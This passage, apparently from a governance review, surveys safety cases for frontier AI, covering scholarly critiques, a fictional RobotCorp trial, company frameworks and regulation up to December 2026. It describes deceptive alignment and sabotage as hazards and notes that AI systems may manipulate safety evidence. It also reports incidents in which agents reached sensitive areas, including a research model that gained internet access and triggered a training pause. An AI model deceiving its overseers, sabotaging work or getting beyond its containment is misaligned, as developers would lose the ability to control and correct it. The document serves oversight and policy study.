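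The complaint about the template is fair, though Barrett and colleagues had supplied much of the missing argument a year earlier. The objection to risk cases is weaker, since they can be a poor replacement for safety cases and still be a useful check on them. As for organisations, AISI had said when it released the template that a full case for a current system would also cover safety culture and staff training. The main criticism stands, because the worked examples mostly start with a finished model, even though the GovAI paper and AISI's article both say that work on a case should run through development.

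Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative case with the top goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards it covers are the model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the case gives the controls applied during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

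They also work through the weapons hazard step by step. The training data contains relevant information, and the developer cannot remove all of it. Training the model on human feedback reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules. Someone with the authority must then accept the remaining risk, and the file records who accepted it and why.

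A record like this would tell a reviewer much more than test scores alone. But the evidence in the sketch comes from separate published studies rather than one real system, so it illustrates the form of a safety case without showing that a developer could complete one. Adopting the methods of safety engineering also would not tell developers how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Aircraft engineers have a good idea of how a design change affects the risk of a crash, but AI developers often know much less about the effects of their changes, which is one reason they rely so heavily on tests.

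Deciding which risks to accept is also harder for AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release carried even a tiny chance of human extinction, multiplying probability by severity would seem to give an infinite risk. They turn to the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Applying that rule requires estimating the benefit of a further safety measure, but experts disagree about both the probability of extinction and how to value the loss.

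### Motivated reasoning and company behaviour

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that writing safety cases is a good use of researchers' time. Greenblatt thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their thinking, and would rather they gathered evidence about the risks. This concern is similar to Leveson's older warning about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so they think the criticism applies to the AI version of the method.

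Barrett and colleagues accept that the writers of a safety case will be biased and propose that opponents challenge their work. They compare the writer to a defence lawyer, who can argue one side without harming the verdict as long as there is a prosecutor. Colleagues outside the writing team would attack the case first, then people outside the company. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a lawyer only holds if the opponents have similar access and resources, and in an AI company the developer controls both. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the four-part scheme of 2024, reports that thinking about safety cases also helped the writers notice failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough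 to happen in use.

Greenblatt's other objection is that companies in a hurry are unlikely to make a safety case that gives high assurance against catastrophe, and unlikely to slow down voluntarily when they fail. Less demanding cases might have some influence, but Greenblatt expects the effect to be small, especially at less responsible companies. Better methods and tougher reviewers do not answer this objection, because neither gives a company an incentive to act on a case that fails. Clymer, too, would for now prefer that companies publish reports on the risks they find, which take less work than safety cases and do not have to conclude that the system is safe.

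### Testing whether decision-makers understand

Even a sound safety case does little good if the person who approves it does not understand it. That risk grows when companies are in a hurry and AI systems write the documents, because a polished case no longer shows that any human has thought it through. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding.

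The decision-maker would write a personal statement, structured as a small safety case, claiming to understand enough to make the decision. It would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and say how to revise it. They may rely on experts for some parts if they explain why that trust is justified. They would also state what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Possible tests include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written analysis.

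A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with help from a research leader and the method's developer. They played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, whose chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, but that case covered only use inside Google. Its threshold was also "severe harm", which reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

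The team could not justify the release as first proposed, so they added more safeguards and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should keep investing in controls and evidence. When they compared their draft with British government guidance on insider threats, they found risks they had missed, such as the agent influencing employees or helping another attacker get access. Writing the personal statements also made them admit gaps in their own understanding, although they had built the case themselves.

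The trial shows that the exercise can improve a safety case. Because the team designed tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, it is not known whether the exercise can distinguish a decision-maker who understands the case from one who has been well coached. The trial also had no comparison group, so an ordinary review might have found the same problems.

Once inability arguments no longer hold, customers such as RobotCorp have to design and justify their own controls. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers supply each model with a safety case that customers can build on and that states the conditions under which its claims hold. Makers of railway and car components already do this.

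## What companies promised and did, 2023 to December 2026

Two AI companies had already promised something like a safety case when AISI published its research plan in August 2024. AISI pointed to the "affirmative cases" in Anthropic's sketch of its rules for ASL-4, one of the company's AI Safety Levels, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. It also pointed to Google DeepMind's framework, which described its second level of protection for released models as a "safety case with red team validation". Both promises concerned models more dangerous than any that existed, so neither company had to write such a case yet.

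### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By early 2026, the policy also required an affirmative case if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4. In that case, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them.

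Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Anthropic had published an earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025, with a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

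These reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case, since each one argues from evidence to a judgment about the risk of a particular model. They are also similar to the risk reports that Clymer recommended. But Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept the argument before it released the model.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with one that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. The demand for a "strong argument" that a model is safe now appears among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following"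 unilaterally.

Under the recommendations, a developer whose AI systems hold a lot of responsibility and could plausibly commit sabotage should argue that those systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. At first the argument may rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. Later it would need some mix of restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the systems have no tendency to deceive. Clymer and colleagues predicted roughly this order. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the developer must also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence.

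Anthropic promises Risk Reports for its own models, which assess overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. This test differs from the one in a safety case because a model could exceed a fixed limit on risk and still pass if Anthropic judged its benefits large enough. It is also looser than Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back any model that would exceed its risk thresholds, although the Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains the change, as Anthropic did. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it did not promise to do so.

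Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic should at least try very hard to do whatever it thinks everyone should have to do. The collective action argument is a reasonable defence for not promising a pause that rivals would ignore, but a weaker one for not promising the written argument, which a company can produce without its rivals' cooperation. The real drawback of that promise may be that Anthropic would face an awkward choice if the written argument failed.

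Anthropic initially aimed to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its Risk Reports, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outsider. It also accepts that companies will disagree about what counts as an adequate argument, and thinks the best solution is probably to have third parties decide.

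### Google DeepMind and the wider industry

Google DeepMind kept the term "safety case". When it announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before externally launching any model that reaches one of its "critical capability levels". It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. It has also published a safety case for use inside Google, which the RobotCorp team found too narrow for a customer to reuse. Google DeepMind has therefore stayed closer than Anthropic to the 2024 proposals, although it reviews its own cases.

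Most other developers promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 20 companies had made the Seoul Commitments and 12 had published a framework. METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, looked for nine common elements. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development. Cohere's framework has none of these three. METR's nine elements do not include a written argument that a particular model is safe, so a company could include all nine without promising a safety case.

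*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Two more researchers checked the results.

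| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
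| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 51%, so some of the gap comes from companies not doing what their rivals already do. The rest is partly due to the standard, which comes from industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They also disclose a conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

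The grades cover what companies wrote, and their practice can be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber abilities. The final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out.

None of the twelve companies defined acceptable risk by both severity and probability, as GovAI's sample safety case had. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be for it to hold a model back. xAI gave a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for accepting the risk of misaligned models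 because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk at a level it considered acceptable. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% on that criterion, because it gave some of the reasoning that a safety case would need. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, a category in which Stelling and colleagues include safety cases. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also let each company judge its safeguards against what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

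Newer frameworks still have these weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI turned to safety cases later and applied them to training. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its internal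 controls as its models reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) notes a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

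OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. Ideally, these documents would eventually amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

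The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It works like this:

1. Before a run starts or continues, the company prepares a case covering how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague who did not write the case writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
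3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run at once.

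The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, OpenAI must investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

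This procedure addresses several criticisms of earlier work. Feakins and colleagues had criticized AI safety cases for starting from a finished model, whereas this one starts before or during training. The procedure also assigns someone to disagree in a dissent report, as Barrett and colleagues had recommended. Under the guidelines, each reviewer can veto a run, so the head of safety can stop one alone, whereas under the Preparedness Framework leaders could overrule the safety group's advice. The head of research, who has a stake in the run, is also a reviewer but cannot approve it over a colleague's objection.

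The objective is the weakest of GovAI's four components here. The scope is a training run, and the guidelines describe the arguments and evidence in some detail, but none of the requirements in 卜's account sets a level of risk that the run must stay below. Two reviewers could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to go ahead. The vetoes make caution the default in such a dispute if at least one reviewer is willing to use one.

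The guidelines also leave the decision entirely inside the company, where only OpenAI's own leaders can veto a run. They call for publishing incident findings but not the safety cases themselves. Some outside scrutiny began in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess how its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes. These assessors can test evidence that a safety case relies on, rather than only read a finished document.

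On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. It also said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a job quickly. Seven weeks earlier, safety cases had still been a goal. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether its documents had met the standard for a safety case or whether the company had started applying the term to documents it could already write.

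OpenAI's pause is some evidence against Greenblatt's view that companies in a hurry are unlikely to slow down voluntarily. But it lasted 11 days and followed an incident, so it does not show what OpenAI would do if a safety case failed before anything had gone wrong.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to demanding a safety argument. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. In a passage that METR quotes, the code also requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Measure 7.2 then requires them to report on each model, justify in detail why its risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These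 are central parts of a safety case, although the code does not use the term. Signing is voluntary, and developers that do not sign can try to show compliance in another way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds and assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law does not require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the fine may discourage the specific commitments that would make a framework useful.

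Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers models and risks as California and the EU define them. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that its internal practices went beyond the law. The promises a regulator can enforce may therefore be narrower than those in a company's best-known policy.

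New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like California's law, it requires frameworks and reports rather than a safety case for each model.

Three proposals before the US Congress would go further by letting the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. All three would set up evaluations and create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could reject a developer's safety argument, as in the nuclear industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier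 AI* (2026), another American proposal, relies more on specific rules. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, and independent examiners inside the companies would check that those safeguards are in place. Developers would no longer have to justify their own thresholds, but the agencies would need to know which safeguards work, and Buhl and colleagues doubted that regulators know this for the newest models.

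Britain still had no statute on frontier AI in December 2026, and AISI's work with developers rested on their cooperation.
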